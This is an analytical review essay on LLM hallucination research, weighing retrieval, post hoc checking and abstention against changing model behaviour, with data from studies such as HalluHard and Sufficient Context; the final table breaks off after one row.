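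Hintsanen tested the gate on 50 questions with three models that are now old: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Some questions were answerable from the supplied text. In others, the answer was missing, two sources conflicted, or the prompt required a confident reply without evidence. The table shows how often each model either answered when it should have abstained or gave a wrong answer to an answerable question.

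| Control | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Gate | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Instruction to abstain without enough evidence | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate and instruction | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The gate's main weakness was conflicting evidence. When two sources disagreed, it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven times out of ten. The models picked one source and kept using it, so their answers were consistent and used words from the context. Hintsanen reports scores of at least 0.67 for *A*, 0.46 for *P* and 0.26 for *C* in these cases. Even these minimum values together give *S* = 0.54, just under the cut-off.

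A plain instruction did better than the gate on this small test, although it also made the two GPT-4o models abstain on one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen still wants both controls, because an instruction relies on the model's judgment of its own evidence, and that judgment may be what has failed. On another 100 questions, with no supporting text, the instruction made GPT-3.5-turbo abstain 62 times, while the gate made it abstain every time. But that test favoured the gate, because *C* is zero when there is no text, so an answer passes only if *A* and *P* add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The test also counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one.

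The contrast between early control and late checking is weak. The gate needs several complete answers before it can calculate its score, and the combined system makes about 22 model calls per question, so the false content already exists when the gate acts. A fact-checker can also run before the user sees anything. The two differ in what they do with an answer: the gate withholds it, whereas a corrector tries to repair it. The gate also leaves the model's weights unchanged, which makes it another downstream remedy, so Hintsanen's argument supports a different outside control.

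### Misreading a correct document

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, think the underlying fault is a wrong internal picture of the world that shows in what the model writes. They say a tester can judge whether a statement is a hallucination only after specifying a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of it the model can see, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources.

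In one of their examples, a model summarises an article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected. The summary gives the right revenue but says the company exceeded expectations. Here the article is the reference world, and it overrides anything the model learned in training. Retrieval gives a model more of the reference world, but this model already has the whole article, so better retrieval can't help.

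They make a similar argument about calibration. Suppose an agent has to submit a form on a web page, but its internal picture of the page leaves out the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it may say that it isn't sure how to continue. That avoids a false statement, but the agent still fails at the task because its picture of the page is wrong. Retrieval also helps little when the answer has to be inferred, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

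This version of the criticism bears most directly on how models read, but it gives developers little guidance on what to do instead. Training a model to read and reason better would improve its internal picture, but developers already try to do that. Liu and colleagues don't present world models as a cure, and they accept that retrieval, verification, calibration and abstention may all reduce hallucinations.

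Liu and colleagues also disagree with Kalai and colleagues about which errors matter. If a model has signs of its own uncertainty but training has taught it to sound confident, Liu and colleagues call the result an incentive error and don't count it as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues treat it as the central case. Both diagnoses could be right about different errors, in which case neither fix alone would be enough.

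### Corrections that don't last

A model may say that it is unsure about a date and then state the same date without qualification three turns later. It may also accept a correction and then repeat the mistake in another form. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) gives the example of a user with favism, an inherited condition in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. The chatbot has the condition in its saved notes, but it suggests aspirin when the user reports painful urination. After the user reminds it about the favism, it suggests nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that carries the same kind of warning.

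Natangelo blames the design of current systems. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, and what companies call memory is usually notes that the system pastes back into the context. These notes may go unused unless the user brings the subject up again. Natangelo argues that larger context windows, retrieval and safety filters "treat symptoms". A filter can block a harmful answer, but the model has not detected an error, and the correction does not bind its later answers. Natangelo thinks assistants need a lasting internal state in which corrections and safety-critical facts constrain every later answer.

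This argument combines two failures. An earlier correction is lost when a new conversation begins unless some system has saved it, and saving it is ordinary engineering. Within a conversation, the correction is normally still in the context. If the model fails to apply it, the problem lies in how the model uses its context, and repeating the correction may not help. Only the second failure gives much support to the criticism of downstream remedies.

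Natangelo's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often either failure happens. The favism conversation is a constructed example, and some of the paper's real cases have simpler explanations. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger to book a flight immediately and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, under a policy that didn't exist. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and ordered it to pay 812 Canadian dollars. Natangelo interprets the chatbot's error partly as a failure to maintain a stable role and goals over time. But the passenger needed only one correct answer, and a chatbot that had looked up the airline's policy might have given it.

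### The argument in premises

The versions of the criticism differ, but most of them fit the following argument.

1. Many hallucinations result from how a model responds. It guesses when it is unsure, or it misreads or misjudges what is in its context.
2. Retrieval, post hoc correction and external confidence thresholds change what goes into the model or what happens to its output. They leave its way of responding as it was.
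3. If a remedy leaves the cause of an error in place, the error can return whenever the remedy fails.
4. All these remedies sometimes fail.
5. Therefore they will leave some hallucinations that a change in the model's way of responding could prevent.
6. Changing how models respond would do more good than improving the remedies.
7. Therefore the remedies address the wrong thing, and developers should concentrate on the model's own behaviour.

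The criticism has a weak form, that the remedies are incomplete (step 5), and a strong form (step 7). Kalai, Yona, Liu and their colleagues all accept that retrieval or added knowledge helps, so they are committed only to the weak form. Natangelo comes closest to the strong form. Hintsanen calls post hoc correction inadequate as a primary strategy, but would replace it with a gate.

The weak claim is hard to deny, since searches miss some documents and checkers miss some errors. OpenAI's test also supports premise 3, because access to a browsing tool had not stopped o3 from bluffing when the tool was disabled.

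A search engine or checker that a developer attaches to a finished model leaves the model's own behaviour unchanged. Self-RAG changes that behaviour, as does training a model to abstain more often, so the criticism applies only to remedies that work entirely from outside the model.

Even for those remedies, premise 3 doesn't show that removing the cause is the best way to prevent the errors. Browsing prevented nine-tenths of o3's errors on SimpleQA's short factual questions without changing the model's tendency to bluff.

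### Whether the model is the right place to intervene

The strong claim is in premise 6, and defenders of the remedies have good replies to it. One is that some errors come from ignorance. If a model's weights don't contain the title of Kalai's dissertation, perfect self-regulation will produce "I don't know", and the user still won't have the title.

An example shows what each approach adds. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a search supplies the answers to 54 of the other 60. For simplicity, assume that every guess is wrong and that searching never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

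| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, no search | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Abstains when it doesn't know, no search | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Guesses, with search | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Abstains when it doesn't know, with search | 94 | 0 | 6 |

The system in the bottom row is clearly the best, so the two approaches complement each other. A developer who could have only one would need to consider how harmful an error would be. Under the scoring rule described above, the model that abstains without search scores 40, and the one that guesses with search scores 94 minus six times the penalty. The scores are equal when the penalty is 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9. Perfect self-regulation without search is better only if users need more than 90% confidence before they act, which may be the case for a drug dose but isn't for most questions people ask a chatbot.

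Another reply is that a checker with outside evidence can catch errors that a model makes with full confidence, because the checker doesn't rely on that confidence. Faithful uncertainty would leave these errors unflagged. Yona and colleagues call them "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge can fix them.

An outside check also addresses part of the control problem, because a system that checks every claim in a legal brief doesn't need the model to identify the doubtful ones. Checking everything takes more work, but self-regulation can reduce that work by directing checks to where they are needed. Some model must also decide which source to rely on when sources conflict. This is a problem of reading and judgment, and it affects the checker as much as the writer.

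The impossibility results are also more useful to defenders of these remedies than their titles suggest. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that every language model will give wrong answers in some possible world. They use diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's technique for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in one sequence, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and all the possible questions in another. They then define the "true" answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model at the same position in the list, so every model is wrong about at least one question. A variation makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

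The theorem by Xu and colleagues implies that no model can guarantee its own freedom from hallucination, however carefully it reasons about or checks its answers. This also applies to a committee of models, which is mathematically one larger model. But they say the theorem doesn't apply once a system receives information about the truth from elsewhere, such as a database or a search engine. They conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids. If the theorem supports either side of the debate, it supports those who want models to use documents and independent checks.

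The theorem of Xu and colleagues gives only weak support to external remedies over self-regulation, because they choose the true answers in their proof specifically to make the models fail. The theorem doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong on the questions that people actually ask, and it doesn't rule out much better self-regulation. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. They describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to models that people use as general problem solvers. Xu and colleagues agree that a model can avoid hallucination if it never answers a question outside its training data.

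The remaining premise, premise 1, concerns how many hallucinations come from the way a model responds. The table above assumes that the model lacked all 60 of the answers it failed to give. Suppose instead that 30 of them were in its weights. A model that used its own knowledge fully would then get 70 right without search and abstain on the other 30. It would match the guessing model with search at a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9. The more answers a model already has but fails to use, the stronger the case for changing the model itself.

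## Whether errors come from missing knowledge or from knowledge misapplied

When a model gets a question wrong, rewording the question can help show whether the model lacks the fact or has failed to use it. Researchers often skip this check. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 48 concluded that fixing errors required, at least in part, outside knowledge or retraining. Of those 48, 41 had not tested whether the errors persisted when the questions were reworded.

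### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues take questions that a model answers wrongly and rephrase each one in up to 30 ways that add no hints. They try the paraphrases under three instructions that ask for a short answer and at five decoding settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. If any answer is right, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every answer is wrong, they call the error expressed uncertainty when at least one answer expresses doubt, and a confabulation when none does.

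The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question in psychology. People who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" readily answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false memories that some patients with brain damage produce to fill gaps.

The table applies the test to the year of Kalai's doctorate, 2001. The models and their answers are invented.

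| Attempt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 2002 | 2002 | 2002 |
| Paraphrase | 2001 | 2005 | 2005 |
| "Output only the answer" | 2002 | 2002 | 2002 |
| More random decoding | 2003 | 2007 | 2007 |
| **Label so far** | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| "If uncertain, say: I don't know" | 2002 | I don't know | 2002 |
| **Final label** | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |

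Kim and colleagues ran the test on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without documents. With ten paraphrases per question, the models' errors divided as follows.

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One more instruction allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

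Most of the errors were on questions the model could answer correctly under some wording. Most of the remaining errors were like Model B's, since confabulations fell from 36% to 4% once an instruction allowed "I don't know". Both results support the critics' view, because the model needed no new facts to answer correctly or to admit ignorance.

The fall to 4% is less impressive from a user's point of view because the label covers all the attempts together. One "I don't know" among dozens of wrong answers is enough for a model to count as uncertain, so Model B does, even though its answer to the original question was an unhedged "2002".

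### What the remedies repaired

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or repairing hallucinations on the same questions, giving them only the original wording. They grouped seven of the methods by stage of intervention. Two alter the network's computation while the model writes, two act on the finished answer, and three bring in outside knowledge. They measured how many of its flagged errors each method turned into right answers.

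Only the outside-knowledge methods repaired a clear share of confabulations, about 20%. The methods that act during writing repaired few of them, and the post hoc methods repaired almost nothing beyond a few semantic illusions. The outside-knowledge methods also repaired more semantic illusions than the other two groups did, even though correcting those errors doesn't strictly require new facts.

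Critics of downstream remedies can point out that some errors were corrected without documents. Methods that used only the model's own uncertainty repaired about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, though only about 4% of the confabulations. Defenders can reply that outside knowledge helped with both, so a developer doesn't have to work out which kind of error it is before running a search. They can also point out that Llama answered the typical semantic illusion correctly on only 13% of paraphrases, and Gemma on 17%, so a system that asked the question thirty ways and kept the most common answer would often still be wrong.

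Each group has too few methods to show how well a whole family of remedies works. One of the three outside-knowledge methods edits facts into the model's weights instead of retrieving documents. Search did far better than 20% for o3 on SimpleQA, one of the two sources of questions here. The two post hoc methods, SelfCheckGPT and UQ Heads, detect errors without consulting documents. Their poor results fit the earlier evidence against correction from memory, but we can learn little from them about systems such as RAC that check claims against sources.

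The study also tested seven detectors based on uncertainty, each scoring answers from 0 to 1 for hallucination. When the labels took account of the "I don't know" instruction, the average score was 0.57 for expressed uncertainty and 0.42 for both kinds of hallucination. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because an admission of doubt is not a hallucination. But the detectors worked from the original question, without that instruction, and only 2% of errors were expressed uncertainty under those conditions. In most of the 32%, the original answer must therefore have sounded sure, like Model B's "2002", and a detector should flag such an answer.

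More seriously, the detectors missed half of the confabulations that persisted even when the model could decline to answer, although individual detectors varied widely. Those that use the model's internal activations did best on confabulations, and those that rely on its wording did worst.

### How much one right answer proves

The re-elicitation test can mistake luck for knowledge. Suppose a model has never seen Kalai's birthday and picks a date at random each time. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 attempts. The chance that at least one is right is

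1 − (364/365)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 34%

In about a third of such cases, the test would indicate a semantic illusion even though the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Real attempts are less independent than this estimate assumes, because models tend to repeat their answers. But when a question has only a few plausible answers, such as one that asks for a country, the model is even more likely to guess correctly by chance.

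The test can also miss knowledge, since an untried paraphrase might have produced the right answer. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of errors in which the model cannot access the fact. They found that the labels mostly stopped changing after about ten paraphrases and that the paraphrases did not, on average, make the right answer more probable.

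The results are very different under a stricter standard for knowledge. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected six answers to each question from each of three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B. It counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. On TriviaQA, 66% of the facts counted as known for Llama and 31% as unknown.

The researchers then asked the models the questions whose answers they knew, using different prompts, such as ordinary requests for help or instructions to be accurate. Between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

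With realistic prompts, Llama gave wrong answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew the answers to. Assuming it also misses every question it doesn't know, it makes roughly 3 errors per 100 questions despite having the knowledge and 31 from ignorance. By this measure, ignorance accounts for about nine errors in ten, whereas Kim and colleagues classed most errors as semantic illusions.

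Much of the gap comes from the studies' different standards for counting a fact as known. If a model has a 13% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, it will fail all six of six attempts 43% of the time and almost never succeed on all six. Simhi and colleagues would usually class such a fact as unknown or leave it out, while Kim and colleagues need only one success to count it as known. The choice of remedy should depend on whether some practical method can reliably elicit the answer.

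Simhi and colleagues tried a method called steering. They computed the model's average activations for right answers and for wrong answers, then added the difference to its activations during generation. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The two kinds of error therefore seem to differ inside the network, but steering left most of both uncorrected.

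Some errors on known facts are also confident. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) again began with questions that models had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked the same questions in another setting, such as in the voice of a child with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Many of these confident errors recurred in a second setting. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27% by one measure of certainty, against about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The larger Gemma 2 27B also made confident errors.

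These are clear cases of misapplied knowledge, yet they favour outside checks over self-regulation, because the model's own confidence gives no warning of them.

### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

Rewording a question can reveal only the answers that a model eventually writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for other answers in the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired each right answer with each wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

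One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, while a probe of its activations ranked all eight correctly.

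On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The re-elicitation test would probably class many of those errors as confabulations.

This hidden knowledge is hard to use. When the researchers chose among the 1,000 sampled answers with the probe, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Gaining the other eight points would require a way to make the model generate the right answer when it is missing from the candidates.

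Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that models often fail at the first token. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, and the share did not fall with model size, up to 72 billion parameters.

One objection is that the first token gives away part of the answer. A model that has to continue from "Prob", for example, can't call Kalai's dissertation "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics". Sok and colleagues tested this by comparing right openings with wrong ones of the same type that the model had considered equally likely. The models continued the right openings more confidently, which suggests that they recognised those openings. But searching over possible first characters without knowing the right answer helped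 little.

Recognition of this kind may not amount to knowledge. A different paper, also called *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), uses probes to read answers from a model's activations, but treats success as evidence only that a particular probe can decode the answer, not that the model knows or believes it.

### Larger models

The best evidence on larger models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original text up to the answer, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig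 at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet frontier models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first. Smaller models more often lacked the facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of them, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%.

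Gemini 3 Pro stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them less often. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The fact that retrieval helps most with obscure subjects is therefore weaker evidence that errors come from missing knowledge, because at least in large models, some of that gain may come from helping the model use facts it has stored but can't recall.

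However, the study's definitions make the recall problem look larger. It counts a fact as stored if the model answers correctly once with a helpful passage, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Three correct answers out of four therefore count as a failure. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. The results don't extend to private documents or events after training, and they may not extend to the titles of dissertations.

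Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between two styles of phrasing in 104 comparisons, which seems to conflict with the finding that rewording recovers many answers. Both can be true if a new phrasing helps on some questions and hurts on others, leaving the overall results about the same.

Reasoning before answering let reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so extra computation helps even when the added text is irrelevant to the question.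 Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer.

Training can improve recall as well. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model's rare correct answers until the model gives them directly. This training adds no new facts, so it can work only if the model sometimes finds the answer by itself.

When a model uses reasoning to recall an answer, the related facts it produces may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts using a model with web search, and found that reasoning containing a false fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Favouring reasoning without false facts improved accuracy, so an outside check can help a model use even the knowledge it already has.

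## Whether models use the documents they are given

A model given the right passage no longer needs to have stored the fact or to recall it, but it still has to read and use the passage correctly. Critics of downstream remedies say that retrieval does not improve this step. If they are right, retrieval should remove errors caused by missing documents but leave many in which the model misused a good document.

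### A test that requires citations

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard, a benchmark designed to stay difficult for models with web search, comes close to testing this. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research questions, such as how survival analysis handles censored observations, come from papers published by 2023, half obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half famous (over 1,000). The models could have seen most of this material in training, so few errors should be due to sources newer than their training data.

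After the model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. In each of law, research and medicine, the researchers sampled 100 conversations and up to five claims per answer. An automatic judge then looked up each cited source.

A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't match the citation, or if the source is real but doesn't fully support the claim. For example, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although its designers had required answers that don't change over time. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge fails a whole coding response if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

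This standard is stricter than requiring claims to be true, because a correct statement fails if it cites the wrong paper. This is partly why the rates below are much higher than the 1.0% of claims that OpenAI found to be wrong in biographies written by GPT-5-thinking with browsing. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed or, for coding, the percentage of responses that failed.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
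|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But with search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus did slightly worse on coding. Some of the remaining failures are probably the judge's mistakes, since it disagreed with human annotators on about 12% of claims.

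### What search fixed and what it left

Fan and colleagues also report results for the research questions. With search, the share of Opus's claims that cited a missing or wrong source fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose source did not support them fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the first share fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and the second from 73.8% to 51.6%.

These categories overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the claims with missing or wrong sources from all the failed claims leaves the ones that cite a real source but misdescribe it. The next table shows the result, assuming all the published rates cover the same claims.

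| Per 100 claims | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or wrong | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Source real, claim unsupported | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Claim supported | 16.0 | 70.4 | 24.7 | 47.4 |

The GPT-5.2 figures are about the best evidence the critics have. Search removed most of the bad citations, but the number of claims that misdescribed a real source barely changed, from 47 per 100 to 46. Calling this problem "untouched" is still too strong, because many more claims now cited a real source, so the unsupported share of those claims fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

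Not all of these claims were misreadings. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, though the judge could. A model might therefore read a paper's abstract, add a detail about its experiments from memory, and cite the paper. Suppose a chatbot finds the catalogue entry for Kalai's dissertation but can't open the dissertation. It can properly cite the entry for the title and year. If it also cites the entry for what the third chapter proves, it is claiming more than it read rather than misreading the source.

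Defenders of retrieval can fairly say that a PDF reader would remove some of these errors, though critics can reply that a model with only an abstract could have kept to what the abstract contained. The missing PDF reader may also explain some of the difference between the two models. Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often than GPT did, and research papers less often, so it may have had more text it could open. The gap between 24% and 49% is therefore not a sound measure of how carefully each model reads.

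Errors became more common later in conversations about law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, but copying can't be the whole explanation, because at most a fifth of the bad references in a first answer reappeared later. In coding conversations, errors became less common. These conversations began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing a single function, which gave models fewer opportunities to make things up.

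More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned longer tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, including some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on invented items and more likely to give a wrong answer on obscure real ones. A system that searches only when the model seems unsure may therefore fail to search for obscure real items, where a search would help most.

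### Whether the documents contained the answer

HalluHard can't distinguish a model that misused good search results from one that had poor results. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated the two by first checking whether the documents could answer the question. For a question *Q* and a context *C*, they define sufficiency as follows:

*C* is sufficient for *Q* if and only if some answer *A*′ is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*.

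The catalogue entry is sufficient for a question about the title of Kalai's dissertation, but a CV that gives only the university and year is not. For a question about the year, two pages that give 2001 and 2002 are insufficient if nothing helps the reader choose between them. A single page with the wrong year is sufficient, because the definition concerns what the documents support and not whether they are true. This is useful in practice because a system can check sufficiency before answering a user, when nobody has supplied the right answer.

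To automate the check, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. A simpler method, searching the text for the correct answer, matched on 81% and requires knowing that answer in advance.

The next table shows how five models from 2024 did on the same 115 cases, as percentages. The documents were sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52. "Wrong" covers every incorrect answer, hedged or not.

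| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

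In whole questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 21 wrong answers, only 2 of them when the documents were sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 30, 9 of them with sufficient documents, and GPT-4o gave 16, 8 of them with sufficient documents. Most of Claude's and Gemini's errors therefore came from answering when the documents were insufficient. Better search or more frequent abstention might have prevented them.

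Models did worse when they had to combine several facts. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly 83% of the time when given sufficient documents, compared with 74% for Claude and 23% for Gemma. In some cases, the grader marked an answer wrong even though it was faithful to the document, because the document disagreed with the benchmark's answer key.

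Supplying documents also made models abstain less often. Joren and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this fall is desirable, since a model should stop abstaining once it has the answer. But the wrong answers in the right-hand half of the table show that models also answered when they should have abstained.

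An obvious remedy is to make the system abstain whenever the rater finds the documents insufficient. That would throw away a lot of good answers. On three standard question sets, the strongest models were right in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient documents. Often they knew the answer already, or the documents supplied one step of the reasoning and the model supplied the rest. Some questions allowed only "yes" or "no", and sometimes the rater was mistaken. (The 115 cases in the table gave much lower figures because the researchers chose questions that depend heavily on their documents.)

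Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rater's verdict with the model's own confidence in a simple statistical model that predicts errors, and withheld the answers with the highest predicted risk. This raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone, but made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue. They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", but its abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%.

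### Documents that mislead

A model given a false document may repeat its errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. They sampled 15 answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, giving the models no passage, the correct passage or the false one. Most questions got almost only right answers when the models had the correct passage, but many got almost only wrong answers when they had the false one.

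The researchers looked closely at questions that a model usually answered correctly by itself and usually got wrong after reading the false passage. Here the model had the knowledge to doubt the document, yet its measured uncertainty stayed low. The measure was

uncertainty = *K* / Σ (*a*ₖ + 1)

where the sum covers the *K* tokens with the highest raw scores at each position, and *a*ₖ is the score of each one. High scores count as evidence, so they lower the uncertainty. A passage that flatly states a falsehood raises the scores of the words in it. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 American election, it named him as president with higher scores than it had given its own answer, Joe Biden.

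The comparison used only the most confident tokens in each answer, which makes low uncertainty somewhat less surprising. The problem is still serious for systems that use token scores to decide when to warn the reader, because the scores reflect how well the context supports a word, and a false document strongly supports the false claims it contains.

Incomplete evidence might also make a model overconfident, though the evidence for this is weak. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions that take three steps to answer, along with ordinary search results and between zero and three of the facts needed. An AUROC-style score measured whether the model sounded more confident on questions where a more thorough search method would have done better, with anything above 0.5 meaning that it did. The score was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with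 two and 0.536 with all three.

Lathkar concludes that a single confirmed fact commits the model to guessing the rest with confidence. A chatbot that has confirmed Kalai's university could well go on to fill in the supervisor and the title just as confidently. But a rise of 0.043 on 160 questions is small. The confidence measure was also based partly on how many names an answer contained, so a model that merely repeated the added fact could have seemed more confident. The fall to near chance with all three facts is easier to believe, and it supports retrieving more.

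### Documents that don't help

Irrelevant documents can also make a model abstain on questions it could have answered. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, mainly on open models of about 7 billion parameters. In their example, a model can state that the 2022 Winter Olympics ended on February 20, but it answers "I don't know" when given a passage about a bobsleigh event at the same Games.

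The researchers varied how many of the ten retrieved passages were useful. When all ten were irrelevant, the models abstained much more often, even on questions they answered reliably without documents. The researchers measured calibration on the questions the models did answer with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

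| Passages supplied | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
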